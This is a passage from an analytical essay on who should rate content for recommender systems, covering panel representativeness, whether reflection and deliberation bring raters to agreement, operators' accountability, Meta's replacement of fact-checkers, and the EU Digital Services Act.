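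Paying raters helps people take part who can't afford to work for nothing, and makes interest in the subject a less important reason to join. But a flat rate still attracts some people more than others. £9 an hour might appeal to a student but not to a surgeon, and a parent may need childcare more than cash. Courts solve this by making jury service compulsory, which a company can't do.

### Lotteries for citizens' assemblies

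Organisers of citizens' assemblies have faced the same problem for years. They usually invite thousands of people at random and then draw a panel from those who volunteer. Some groups, such as graduates, tend to accept more often than others, so the organisers set quotas for characteristics like age, gender and education.

Quotas conflict with giving every volunteer an equal chance of selection. Suppose 100 volunteers, 80 of them graduates, compete for ten places. If the quotas require four graduates and six non-graduates, each graduate has a 5% chance and each non-graduate has a 30% chance. With six or seven overlapping quotas, people with some combinations of characteristics become very hard to place. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) found that a widely used selection method gave some volunteers almost no chance of being chosen.

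Their alternative, called LEXIMIN, makes the smallest chance as large as the quotas allow, then the second smallest, and so on:

1. It finds some panels that satisfy every quota.
2. It works out how likely each of these panels should be so that the volunteers' chances are as fair as possible.
3. It looks for another valid panel that would make the chances fairer, adds it to the collection and repeats the calculation.
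4. When no further panel would help, it draws one panel at random, using the probabilities it has calculated.

One assembly had 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, so each would have had a 6.4% chance of selection if all had equal chances. Under the older selection method, the volunteer least likely to be chosen had at most a 0.03% chance. A newer method, LEXIMIN, raised that minimum to 2.6%. Across ten assemblies, the lowest chance any volunteer had under LEXIMIN was between 26% and 65% of an equal chance. One British organisation had used LEXIMIN to select more than 40 panels by June 2021.

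Choosing raters with LEXIMIN would be a clear improvement on picking whoever applied first, and it would stop staff from choosing people they liked. But the algorithm equalises chances of selection only among those who volunteered. If 97% of the people invited said no, it cannot correct for how they differ from the 3% who said yes.

### Same demographics, different values

Weights and quotas can correct a panel only for characteristics the operator has recorded. Suppose half the men and half the women who use an app are religious, and that 1% of religious users and 3% of the others agree to rate posts. Men and women join at the same rate, so the panel has the same proportion of each as the app's users, but only a quarter of its members are religious. The same could be true within every combination of age, education and region, and the operator would find nothing wrong when checking the panel's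 demographics.

A panel can remain unrepresentative even after it is weighted to match the population, as a Census Bureau survey shows. Only 14% of its respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of American adults. Weighting raised that share to 39% and also adjusted for race, yet the survey still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May 2021. People who answered a government survey were evidently more likely to be vaccinated than people of similar education and race who ignored it. Politics may be part of the reason, but the Bureau isn't allowed to ask about it.

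An operator can ask its raters about religion, politics or taste and weight their judgments accordingly, but only if it knows how common each answer is among all its users. Censuses don't record traits such as enjoying sarcasm or distrusting experts, and the operator may not realize which traits matter until it sees an odd result.

A better check would be to recruit a few hundred users at random, with enough follow-up and pay that most agree, and have them rate some of the posts the panel has already rated. If the two groups rank those posts similarly, the operator has some evidence that its panel judges as its users would. If they don't, Meng's argument gives the operator reason to trust the random sample far more than its small size would seem to justify. The operator can check its panel's quick reactions more easily than its considered judgments, because it is realistic to get most of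 several hundred people to answer a short questionnaire but much harder to get them to spend five hours on each judgment.

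## Whether reflection would bring raters together

An unrepresentative panel would do little harm if careful thought led everyone to the same judgments. The operator could hire the cheapest raters, because its own staff, experts and a random sample of users would all eventually agree, even if the experts got there much faster. Personal rankings would also be mostly pointless, except where people's circumstances differ, such as the languages they read. If reflection left disagreements unchanged, the choice of raters would matter as much for considered judgments as for quick ones, and it would matter more if reflection widened those disagreements.

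### How much agreement would be enough

Raters don't have to agree completely. In the earlier example of two groups rating posts X and Y, X came first once group A made up more than two-thirds of the panel. Suppose reflection moves both groups towards the midpoint between their ratings of each post:

| Disagreement that remains | Group A's ratings (X, Y) | Group B's ratings (X, Y) | Share of group A above which X comes first |
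|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4, 3 | 2, 4 | 67% |
| 75% | 3.75, 3.13 | 2.25, 3.88 | 72% |
| 50% | 3.5, 3.25 | 2.5, 3.75 | 83% |
| 25% | 3.25, 3.38 | 2.75, 3.63 | Never |

Once more than two-thirds of the disagreement is gone, both groups prefer Y, and the mix of raters no longer affects the order. But the order also depends on which opinion the groups converge on. If group B adopted group A's opinion instead, X would always come first.

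### Where philosophers expect reflection to lead

Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which he named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), is the best-known account of how to think through a moral question. A person starts with firm judgments about particular cases and looks for principles that explain them. When a judgment and a principle conflict, the person revises whichever seems weaker, and continues until the judgments and principles fit together.

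Suppose two raters, Maya and Tom, both dislike a prank video that humiliates a passer-by, enjoy a sketch that humiliates a government minister, and believe that nobody should have to suffer public humiliation. These views are inconsistent. Maya keeps the principle and decides that the sketch is cruel too, while Tom keeps his opinion of the sketch and limits the principle to private citizens. Both have reached an equilibrium, but they now disagree about the sketch, which they had agreed on before reflecting.

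Critics of the method object that people who start with different convictions will reach different equilibria, and that the method gives no way to choose between them. Rawls set aside the question of whether two people's equilibria would match. If the critics are right, an operator can't make up for a narrow panel by giving it more time to reflect. The operator needs raters who start with varied convictions and a rule for combining their final verdicts.

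In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine them all at once, has no personal stake, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. If all such observers would react alike, one would be enough, and an operator should look for the few people who come closest to this ideal. But Richard Brandt soon objected that two observers could meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently. His objection is hard to test because nobody can imagine how someone who knew everything would feel about a video.

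Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), defines a value as something we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, meaning when we imagine it as fully as possible. To value something is to want to want it. A rater who keeps opening gossip videos but wishes they had no appeal doesn't value them in this sense. An operator that followed Lewis would spend less on finding wise raters and more on showing ordinary ones what each outcome would be like for the people involved.

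Lewis also asks who "we" are, a question much like the operator's about its target population. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, describes the recurring problem of what theories of this kind should say if people do not share the same dispositions. One possible answer is that something can be a value for some people and not for others. A panel could then represent only people who would respond as its members do.

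Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes that a superintelligent AI should aim for roughly what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. The AI would start from everyone alive and look for wishes on which these improved people agree. It would consider how strong and settled a wish is as well as how many people share it, so a strong, settled wish of 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. He also suggests requiring less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, although later in the same essay he moves these rules out of the AI's starting design.

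Two of Yudkowsky's terms are useful for rankings. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result of someone's reflection is. If a rater would love a documentary after one introduction and hate it after another, a single predicted rating doesn't show that. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. Yudkowsky warns that someone helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept, and the same seems right for the operator of a ranking system. If users hear why a panel rated a post highly and still disagree, the operator can't reasonably claim to be giving them what they really want.

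Yudkowsky didn't assume that everyone would agree about everything, and he wanted the attempt to stop safely if people's wishes proved too chaotic. *CEV*, an online discussion of his proposal, includes the objection that agreement becomes harder the further the extrapolation goes, because people's ideals differ more than the choices they make under practical constraints. A suggested remedy is to first find out what people agree on, then extrapolate from that. An operator could start with posts that raters from different groups already like and ask the raters to reflect only on those. This would probably produce more agreement, but it would leave out any post that one group would come to like only after thinking about it.

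### Which procedure counts as reflection

Raters should clearly change a rating when they learn a relevant fact they had missed. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew, he would ask for box B. Similarly, a rater who liked a video about a herbal cure and changes the rating after learning that the herb is poisonous has corrected a mistake by their own standards.

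Changes in what people value are harder to assess. Suppose an operator pays half its raters to watch slow foreign films for a month and the other half to watch stand-up comedy. Each group might come to love what it watched and sincerely believe that its judgment had improved. That belief is weak evidence of improvement, since a process that changes people's tastes can easily change their opinion of the process too. Mill would have both groups watch both kinds, but their final preferences might still depend on which they watched first.

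An operator can test a procedure for judging facts by checking how often it gives the right answer. This test doesn't work for values if the right answer is defined as whatever the procedure produces. The operator could ask the raters which procedure they trust, but they may disagree or feel torn, and to settle the question by reflecting, they would first have to choose a way to reflect. Giving them more time doesn't remove the problem, because five hours of thought might overturn the verdict of one, and fifty might overturn the verdict of five. A rater who studied every post for a year would also become so unlike the users that the users might reasonably ignore the result.

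The operator has to decide what the raters read, in what order, whether they talk to each other and when they stop reflecting. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable definitions of extrapolation might lead to different results. An operator can test how much the procedure affects its own ranking by giving similar groups of raters different procedures. If the groups produce nearly the same rankings, it can use the cheapest procedure. Otherwise, its choice of procedure may affect the ranking as much as its choice of raters.

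### Thinking longer about headlines

Psychologists disagree about whether thinking reduces political bias or makes it worse. Some believe that people use reasoning mainly to defend what their side already believes. They point out that Americans who are good with numbers are more politically divided over climate change and gun control. Others think that people believe false news mostly because they don't stop to think.

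Bago, Rand and Pennycook (*Fake news, fast and slow*, 2020) tested these theories on 1,012 people recruited online. Each person judged the accuracy of 16 published headlines, half of them false. Half favored Republicans and half favored Democrats. One group saw each headline twice. The first time, they had seven seconds to answer while remembering a pattern of five dots, which left little attention for thinking. The second time, they could take as long as they liked. Another group answered only once, with no time limit or memory task.

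People were less likely to believe false headlines on their second answer, but just as likely to believe true ones. Dividing the odds of believing a true headline by the odds of believing a false one shows how well people told them apart. In a logistic regression, this ratio was about 43% higher for second answers than for first ones. In an earlier test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines, it was about 60% higher.

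People were also more likely to believe headlines that suited their own party, and thinking longer hardly affected this. The estimated change in the political gap was less than 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 15% in one direction to 19% in the other. This is good evidence against a large change, but a modest one is still possible. A panel of Democrats and a panel of Republicans would both have become more accurate by thinking longer, but they would still have given the operator different answers.

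The rushed first answer also seems to have influenced the second. On headlines that went against their politics, people who had answered in a hurry did slightly worse on their second answer than people who had never been under pressure. An operator that wants considered judgments should therefore be careful about also asking the same raters for a first impression, as the slow-judgments project deliberately did.

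Bago and colleagues acknowledge that their participants weren't a representative sample and that few of them believed the false headlines to begin with. Participants also judged headlines without researching the stories behind them. Someone might overcome political bias by spending an hour checking a story, but not by just thinking harder about the headline.

### Kornblith's doubts about reflection

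The philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues in *On Reflection* (2012) that philosophers greatly overrate reflection. *On The Epistemic Value of Reflection* (Ambardekar, 2024) separates Kornblith's case into two arguments and answers each.

Kornblith first argues that people often don't know why they believe what they do. In a well-known experiment, shoppers chose the stockings at the right-hand end of a display about four times as often as those at the left-hand end, then explained their choice by the knit or the workmanship. If people invent their reasons like this, examining those reasons won't reveal much. Ambardekar replies that people can correct a belief without knowing why they held it. For example, a detective who suspects the butler out of prejudice can recheck the evidence and realise that the businessman did it, without ever discovering the prejudice. This suggests that an operator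 should ask its raters to look at a post again and check its sources, which is more useful than asking them to justify the rating they have already given.

Kornblith's second argument is that reflection rarely changes people's minds, and may make them more stubborn when it has any effect. People look for evidence on their own side, remember it better and accept it more easily, so they become more confident without becoming more accurate. Bago and colleagues found that people corrected some of their mistakes by thinking alone, which counts against the strongest version of this argument. But those people had given their first answers only moments earlier, and a belief held for twenty years is probably much harder to change.

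Ambardekar accepts the second argument about solitary reflection for the sake of the debate, but denies that it applies to people who reason together. People scrutinize other people's arguments more sharply than their own. In one experiment, researchers tricked participants into thinking that their own earlier arguments came from another person, and more than half of those who believed this rejected the arguments.

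Groups also do well on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. If five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100? The answer is five minutes, but most people say 100. Ambardekar cites a report that 83% of people working alone get at least one of three such questions wrong, while groups of three or more get them all right. One person usually sees the answer and can show the others why it's right.

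This is a convincing reply for puzzles, but less so for questions whose answers nobody can prove. Ambardekar notes that people sometimes hold their views more firmly when others challenge them on religion, politics or morality, and that groups of like-minded people tend to become more extreme. He thinks discussion works best among people who think in varied ways but differ only moderately in ideology. He doesn't claim to have shown that group reflection is reliable overall.

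### What happens when raters talk

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polls, which test on a large scale how discussion changes people's opinions. The organisers survey a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing material and bring them together for a weekend. Participants discuss the issues in small groups with a moderator, question experts and then answer the survey again. In the first of these polls, held in Manchester in 1994, the share of participants who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57% to 38%.

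In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a weekend discussing subjects such as immigration and the economy. Among Republicans, support for requiring undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for government savings bonds for newborn children fell from 62% to 21%. Fishkin and his colleagues reported in 2021 that the two parties had moved much closer together. About a year after the weekend, the participants' voting still differed from that of a control group.

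People can also come to agree on what a dispute is about without agreeing on the answer. Christian List and his co-authors (2013) found, in data from several deliberative polls, that discussion brought people's preferences closer to being *single-peaked*, meaning that the options can be arranged along one line so that each person likes them less the further they are from that person's favourite point. Discussion did not generally increase agreement about which option was best.

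Single-peaked preferences help with the voting problem described earlier, in which no order could satisfy every majority of three raters (A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B). Suppose the raters talk and decide that the posts differ mainly in how serious they are, with A the lightest, B in the middle and C the most serious. The third rater, who likes serious posts, now ranks them C, B, A. Two of the three raters then prefer B to A, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The operator can defend the order B, C, A because it satisfies every majority, even though the raters still have different favourites.

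In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about 60 people in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Some came from Boulder, a liberal city, and the others from Colorado Springs, a conservative one, and people talked only with others from their own city. After the discussions, the liberal groups were more liberal and most of the conservative groups were more conservative. Members of each group agreed with one another more than before, but the gap between the cities grew.

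The mix of people in each group probably explains much of the difference from the deliberative polls, though the polls also had moderators and balanced briefings, and didn't ask groups to reach a verdict. If an operator recruits a lopsided panel, deliberation may therefore produce judgments further from its users' opinions than quick ratings from the same people would.

Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2019) studied smaller groups, in two experiments with 3,288 and 986 people from live audiences in two countries. Participants judged how acceptable a controversial action was in several moral scenarios, then tried to agree on an answer in groups of three. Groups that agreed often included a confident moderate and people with extreme opinions who weren't very sure of them. The confident moderates had the most influence. Their confidence made agreement more likely, but it isn't evidence that they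 were right, and a group with a different moderate might have settled on a different answer.

Language models can also mediate. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, built a system that reads each participant's opinion on a political question and drafts a statement for the group to endorse. Participants criticise the draft and the system revises it. In experiments with 5,734 people in total, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Their opinions also moved closer together, and the researchers repeated this result with a representative British sample.

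The successful statements gave weight to dissenting opinions while broadly following the majority. This is a promising way to find wording that people can accept, but people who accept the same statement may still make different judgments. Five people might all endorse "news should be prominent but not overwhelming" and still rank a particular news story in five different positions.

### Agreement on facts and agreement on values

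Discussion can make a group more accurate when a question has a known answer. In an earlier experiment, Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked 5,180 people questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, then had them agree on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. The moral scenarios had no known answer, so agreement on them couldn't show that anyone's judgment had improved.

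Many disagreements involve both kinds of question. Two people who argue about prison may disagree about whether it reduces crime, how much suffering a criminal deserves, or both. So some of the movement in the deliberative polls may have come from people learning facts while their values stayed much the same. That would still be useful to an operator, since the ratings would change for a good reason, but more information wouldn't necessarily resolve the remaining disagreements.

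Two raters who disagree about the herbal cure will probably agree once they have both read the medical trials. They may still disagree about whether a report on abortion law belongs above a cookery video, even if they both know the report is accurate. An operator that asks only whether each post is worth people's time can't distinguish these disagreements. If it asks separately whether the post is accurate and how much it matters, it can see which answers converge after reflection. It could then use a smaller panel for those and spend more on recruiting a good sample for the rest. It shouldn't assume in advance that raters will readily agree about accuracy after reflection, because the political gap that remained in Bago and colleagues' experiment was about whether events had happened.

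### Telling agreement from conformity

People sometimes agree with a group only because they don't want to stand out. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants had to say which of several lines matched another in length, after actors had all given the same obviously wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about a third of the time, but much less often when they wrote their answers in private. An operator can guard against this by having raters discuss a post together and then rate it alone, perhaps a few days later.

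An operator can't tell from private ratings whether a different group would have agreed on the same thing. Suppose raters' opinions of a post have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the operator divides the raters at random into panels of six. Before any discussion, the panels' average ratings will have a standard deviation of 1/√6, or about 0.41 points. If the members of each panel then adopt its average, every panel becomes unanimous, but the panels' verdicts still have a standard deviation of about 0.41 points. The operator sees perfect agreement within each panel, but the result depends on who was on the panel exactly as much as it did before the discussion.

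To learn whether reflection makes the choice of raters matter less, the operator therefore has to compare panels that haven't spoken to each other. If, after discussion, their verdicts on the same posts vary by clearly less than 0.41 points, something other than compromise has brought them together, such as shared evidence or a good argument that several panels found independently. The operator should also compare panels drawn from different groups of users, since random panels from one pool may all move in the same direction. The groups within Boulder might have passed the first test, but by comparing them with groups in Colorado Springs, the operator would have learned that its result depended on the city it recruited from.

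## Who should choose the panel and who can check it

An operator that compared panels from Boulder and Colorado Springs would have two sets of ratings to choose from, and it may well prefer one for commercial reasons. A video app, for example, earns more from advertising when people watch for longer, so a panel that found long, gripping videos worthwhile would give the company a respectable reason to keep recommending them. The same company recruits the raters, words the question, picks the videos they see and decides whom to dismiss. Ekstrand and colleagues describe this as the normal arrangement, in which the people who design a recommender also set the goals by which they evaluate it, and users can give only the kinds of feedback the designers have provided for.

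The company could get a more favourable panel without any dishonesty if its staff simply trusted the panel design whose results looked most sensible to them. Suppose it considers four ways of recruiting raters, three wordings of the question and two screening tests, which makes 24 defensible versions of the panel. Suppose also that the share of raters who call long videos worthwhile varies between versions with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the versions varied independently, the most favourable would on average be about 6 points above the mean. The real advantage would be smaller, because many versions share a wording or a recruitment method.

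Even well-meaning organisers can end up speaking for people they didn't consult. When Stray, Halevy and colleagues tried to list the values that matter for recommenders in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2024), they faced the question "valuable to whom?" They invited people from a network of roughly 100 organisations to a workshop. Of the 29 participants who described themselves beforehand, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities, and almost everyone at the workshop lived in the United States. The organisers had expected this, so they added ethical traditions from other parts of the world themselves. That was sensible, but it meant that a group of authors that included staff of Meta, Google and Spotify decided how to represent people who weren't there.

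### Hiding behind the panel

Coyne worries that operators can use raters to shift the blame, and compares this to *agency laundering*, a term from Rubel, Castro and Pham's *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). The paper's main example is a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it, but doesn't want to face the people who teach it. She hands the decision to a committee of colleagues who she knows want the subject gone. When the teachers complain, she tells them that the committee decided.

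Rubel and colleagues break this down into five conditions. The video app would meet them like this:

1. The company is morally responsible for what it recommends.
2. It brings in a panel, whose ratings help to cause the ranking.
3. It tells the public that the panel has some quality that matters, such as being independent or representative.
4. This hides how far the company caused the result itself. It recruited people who already watched long videos for hours a day, and it knew roughly what they would say.
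5. It therefore fails to account for the result. When a parent asks why the app keeps a child watching until midnight, the company replies that its users judged these videos worthwhile.

It was wrong to prevent people from asking for the real reasons, even if the chair was right to abolish the subject and the videos are excellent. The teachers can ask the chair why she set up a committee, but they won't learn from her answer why she wanted the subject gone.

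In a second version of the story, hardly anyone supports the subject, and the chair knows that any full committee would abolish it. She delegates the decision because she believes departments should govern themselves. Rubel and colleagues don't count this as laundering, since she only has to explain why she delegated, and she can do that honestly. An operator can therefore foresee its panel's verdict without doing anything wrong. Outsiders can't see the operator's motives, but they can ask whether it fixed the recruitment rules before seeing any ratings, and whether it has ever acted on a verdict that cost it money.

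The operator of a ranking system can also deflect responsibility onto the predictor that stands between the raters and the feed. In 2017 the news organisation ProPublica found that Facebook's advertising system let advertisers target users who had described themselves as "Jew haters", and suggested more categories to enlarge the audience. Facebook answered that algorithms had built the categories and that it had never intended this use. Rubel and colleagues count that answer as laundering, because it drew attention to the algorithm and away from Facebook's decision to run it with so little supervision. They accept that people will disagree about how much Facebook was responsible for, but argue that it laundered whatever responsibility it had.

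An operator can answer the complaint about honesty by being open about whose judgment it uses, as OpenAI was with InstructGPT, but this doesn't answer the complaint that the company has too much power.

### Which deciders people accept

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, showed 93 American Facebook users four decisions each about whether a post should stay up. The researchers chose nine real posts that divided people sharply. They randomly assigned the outcome and the supposed decider, which was a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants answered five questions, including whether the decider was trustworthy and whether it should have the authority to decide. The researchers added the answers into a score with a 20-point range.

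Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries, which the researchers had expected to do best, and 1.8 points higher than algorithms. The other gaps, including the experts' lead over contractors, were too small to be sure of. About 30% of participants worried that jurors would apply their own beliefs, and 26% worried that nobody had vetted the jurors properly. Yet participants knew almost nothing about the experts either, and one asked, "what are the experts experts in?"

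Agreement with the decision mattered far more than who had made it. The score differed by about 7.4 points between people who most disagreed with an outcome and people who most agreed with it. The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate?* describes a similar experiment with 607 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan. Agreement was again the most consistent influence, and it made little difference whether an algorithm, a human moderator, a government agency or a civil society organisation made the decision.

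Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, dealt with this by asking 3,000 Americans to suppose that they disagreed with the decision. Each person rated 20 imaginary juries whose job was to say whether online content was harmfully misleading. These are the estimated averages on a scale from 1 to 7, for juries whose members didn't discuss the content:

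| Decider | Perceived legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Three experts on the subject | 4.2 |
| Three professional fact-checkers | 4.1 |
| Three professional journalists | 3.7 |
| Three lay people, from a politically balanced jury | 3.6 |
| Three lay people, from a nationally representative pool | 3.4 |
| Three users of the platform | 3.2 |
| A computer algorithm | 3.0 |
| The head of the social media company | 2.8 |
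| A coin flip | 2.8 |

Lay juries scored higher when they had 30 members instead of three, when members had to pass a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and usually when they discussed the content. A jury of 3,000 did no better than one of 30. A nationally representative jury with all three features scored 4.2, the same as the subject experts, though experts who discussed the content scored about 4.3. But when participants had to choose between two deciders, they picked the best lay juries about as often as the best experts.

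Republicans trusted experts less than Democrats did, but still trusted them more than a basic lay jury. They rated the best lay juries above the best expert panels, while Democrats did the reverse. Republicans also rated lay juries higher for passing the knowledge test. Martel and colleagues infer that Republicans object to who the experts are, not to expertise.

The score for the head of the company is awkward for operators that claim the right to decide, but it doesn't refute them. Both American experiments measured whether people accept a decider, which Pan and colleagues distinguish from whether the decider is entitled to be obeyed. An operator that wanted only acceptance could recruit three professors who agreed with it. The chair's hand-picked committee might also do very well in such a survey if respondents didn't know how she had picked it, while a fair panel will lose support whenever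 it makes an unpopular decision.

Also, neither experiment was about ranking. When a platform removes a post, its author usually finds out and can complain, but if a panel's ratings move a post from third place to fortieth, hardly anyone knows there was a decision they could accept or reject.

### Meta's dispute with the fact-checkers

Facebook began working with outside fact-checkers in December 2016 and reduced the reach of posts they rated false. By 2020 it had 80 partner organisations, all of which had signed the code of the International Fact-Checking Network, so Facebook wasn't the only judge of their competence. On 7 January 2025, its parent company, Meta, announced that it would replace the fact-checkers in the United States with notes written and rated by users.

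Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the old system had reached the point of "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (Hammer, 2025, *Meta ends fact-checking program on Facebook and Instagram*). Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, said the same approach had worked on X (OPB, 2025, *Meta replaces fact-checking with X-style community notes*). The think tank ITIF argued that the United States should let platforms try different models (ITIF, 2025, *Meta Community Notes and Content Moderation in a Free Market*).

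Meta's error figures don't support the complaint about fact-checkers. The BayNet's *Meta Ends Fact-Checking Restrictions* repeats the company's estimate that up to 20% of its removals in December 2024 may have been errors. But fact-checkers only rated posts, while Meta made the removals under its own rules, and Kaplan blamed the mistakes on complex automated systems.

Critics suspected a political motive. Isaac and Schleifer (2025), in *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term*, described the change as a sign that Meta was repositioning itself for the new presidency. Fu (2025), in *Does crowdsourced fact-checking work?*, reported that experts were sceptical of the plan. Her article appeared on the website of PolitiFact, which also had a stake in the decision because it was one of the partners about to lose the work.

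The evidence on accuracy favours using both crowds and professional fact-checkers. MIT Sloan cites a study in which X's notes about COVID-19 vaccines agreed with expert judgment about 97.5% of the time, which suggests that a well-designed volunteer system can be reliable on a politically divisive subject. The study doesn't show how many misleading posts got no note. David Rand, whose research supports the use of lay judgments, wants crowds to complement fact-checkers. Martel and colleagues doubt that even right-leaning users want to drop the fact-checkers. However, their survey described selected juries, which differ from Meta's system of volunteers whose ratings count only when opponents agree.

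Meta changed the ranking more by changing how it used ratings than by replacing the raters. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* confirmed that the company had stopped demoting posts as misinformation altogether. Kaplan then told Fox News that Meta would not limit the distribution of posts with notes. In the United States, Meta therefore ended the fact-checkers' influence over the feed rather than giving it to a different panel.

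Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark* points out that X has never demoted posts for having notes either. A note can still reduce a post's reach indirectly, because people who see the note tend to interact with the post less, and a ranking based on engagement will then show the post to fewer people. But this can only happen if the note is published. In September 2025 Meta executive Guy Rosen said that contributors had written 15,000 notes since April and that 6% of them had met the programme's rules for publication.

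In 2026, Meta still uses user notes in place of fact-checkers in the United States. Its 2025 decision to replace them didn't cover other countries, and late that year Meta asked its Oversight Board how to decide which countries to leave out if it extended the notes abroad.

### Governments that put pressure on raters

A government can also influence who rates the news by making the work risky. NewsGuard, an American company, employs journalists to score news websites from 0 to 100 on criteria such as whether the sites correct their errors. Advertisers use the scores to decide where to place ads. In November 2024, Brendan Carr, who became chairman of the Federal Communications Commission two months later, wrote to Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft about their dealings with NewsGuard, which he accused of taking part in censorship.

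In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from NewsGuard, which rates news sites for advertisers. The FTC also approved a merger of two large advertising groups on condition that the new firm didn't steer advertisers away from publishers for political reasons. NewsGuard says the wording prevents the firm from using NewsGuard's ratings, and it sued the FTC in February 2026. In December 2025, the State Department barred Clare Melford, who runs a similar British organisation called the Global Disinformation Index, from entering the country.

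Officials complain that such ratings take money away from conservative outlets. This is fair to investigate, because raters who affect other people's income should expect to be checked. A politically mixed panel could score a sample of the same websites on the same criteria and publish its results for comparison. An official demand for documents makes the raters spend money and lose clients before anyone has shown that they are biased. It also breaks Rawls's first condition for a considered judgment, that the judge shouldn't suffer for deciding either way.

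### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 gives outsiders some right to see how a ranking works. Article 27 applies to all online platforms except those of small companies. The other articles below apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Article | What the operator must do | What it leaves unsaid about raters |
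|---|---|---|
| 27 | State in its terms of service which criteria matter most in its recommendations and why. If it offers several rankings, let users switch easily. | Who gave the ratings, if predicted ratings are one of the criteria |
| 34 | Assess at least once a year the serious risks that its service creates, for example to elections, basic rights or children, including risks from its recommender | Whether an unrepresentative panel is such a risk |
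| 35 | Take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, which may include testing and changing the recommender | Whether to test it with different raters |
| 37 | Pay for a yearly independent audit of whether it obeys the act | Whether auditors should examine the ratings themselves |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user | Whose judgments decide the order in that version |
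| 40 | Give regulators data and explain the recommender's design and testing on request, and give approved researchers data for studying the serious risks | Whether raters' records are part of that data |

Article 42 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report how many content moderators they have for each EU language and what their qualifications are. The act has no similar requirement for raters, although a rating that trains a predictor can affect far more posts than one moderator's decision. An operator could fully comply with Article 27 by listing "how worthwhile people find similar posts" without revealing that the ratings came from 30 contractors in one city.

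Article 38 might even increase a panel's influence. A feed that ranks posts by a panel's average rating, in the same order for every user, wouldn't have to profile anybody, so it could serve as the alternative to a personal ranking.

Article 40 is probably the most useful for checking raters. A researcher could ask for the ratings and anonymised information about the people who gave them, then test whether different raters would have changed the ranking. But the researcher would have to connect the request to one of the serious risks, and the operator could ask the regulator to amend the request to protect trade secrets. The audits under Article 37 also have a weakness, because the operator chooses and pays the auditor, though the fee can't depend on the findings and the same firm can't audit for more than ten years in a row.

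The European Commission has started to enforce these rules. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. In January 2026 it extended an investigation of X to cover its recommender, and in February it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalised recommendations, broke the act. In a private lawsuit, a Dutch court ordered Meta in October 2025 to respect users' choice of a feed without profiling, because its apps kept switching them back. None of these cases depended on who had rated the posts.

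### Five ways to check or limit the operator

| Remedy | What it would catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the panel's composition | Obvious gaps, such as a panel with nobody over 60 | Differences in values that the operator never recorded | Some risk to raters' privacy |
| Outside recruitment | Staff choosing people they expect to agree with them | Bias in the criteria that the operator gives the recruiter | The recruiter's fee |
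| Re-rating a sample with a second panel | Differences in judgment, whatever caused them | Faults that both panels share | Thousands of new judgments |
| A binding mini-public | The operator's self-interest in any choice it hands over | Blind spots that most of the public shares | Time, and the operator's loss of control |
| User choice among rankings | Rankings that users can tell they dislike | Harm to other people, and good posts that users never see | Building and maintaining several rankings |

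Publication is the easiest remedy, and operators could make it much more informative with little extra work. They could publish the exact question, the screening test, the number of raters they dismissed, and how the ranking would change if those raters' answers were included. They could also commit to a recruitment method and a wording before collecting any ratings, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. The video app's staff would then have one version of the panel instead of 24 to choose from. Published details about raters should stay fairly coarse, because a rater's age, town and religion together might identify them to an advertiser or a campaign group.

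An outside recruiter is only as independent as its contract allows. Facebook hired its community reviewers through a contractor and had YouGov check them, but a contractor that wants more work has a reason to avoid unwelcome results. Outsiders also depend on the operator for information. Full Fact (2020), a British charity, reported on Facebook's fact-checking programme as one of its partners and called it valuable. But the charity had taken no part in Facebook's internal decisions and wanted more data on how its checks affected users.

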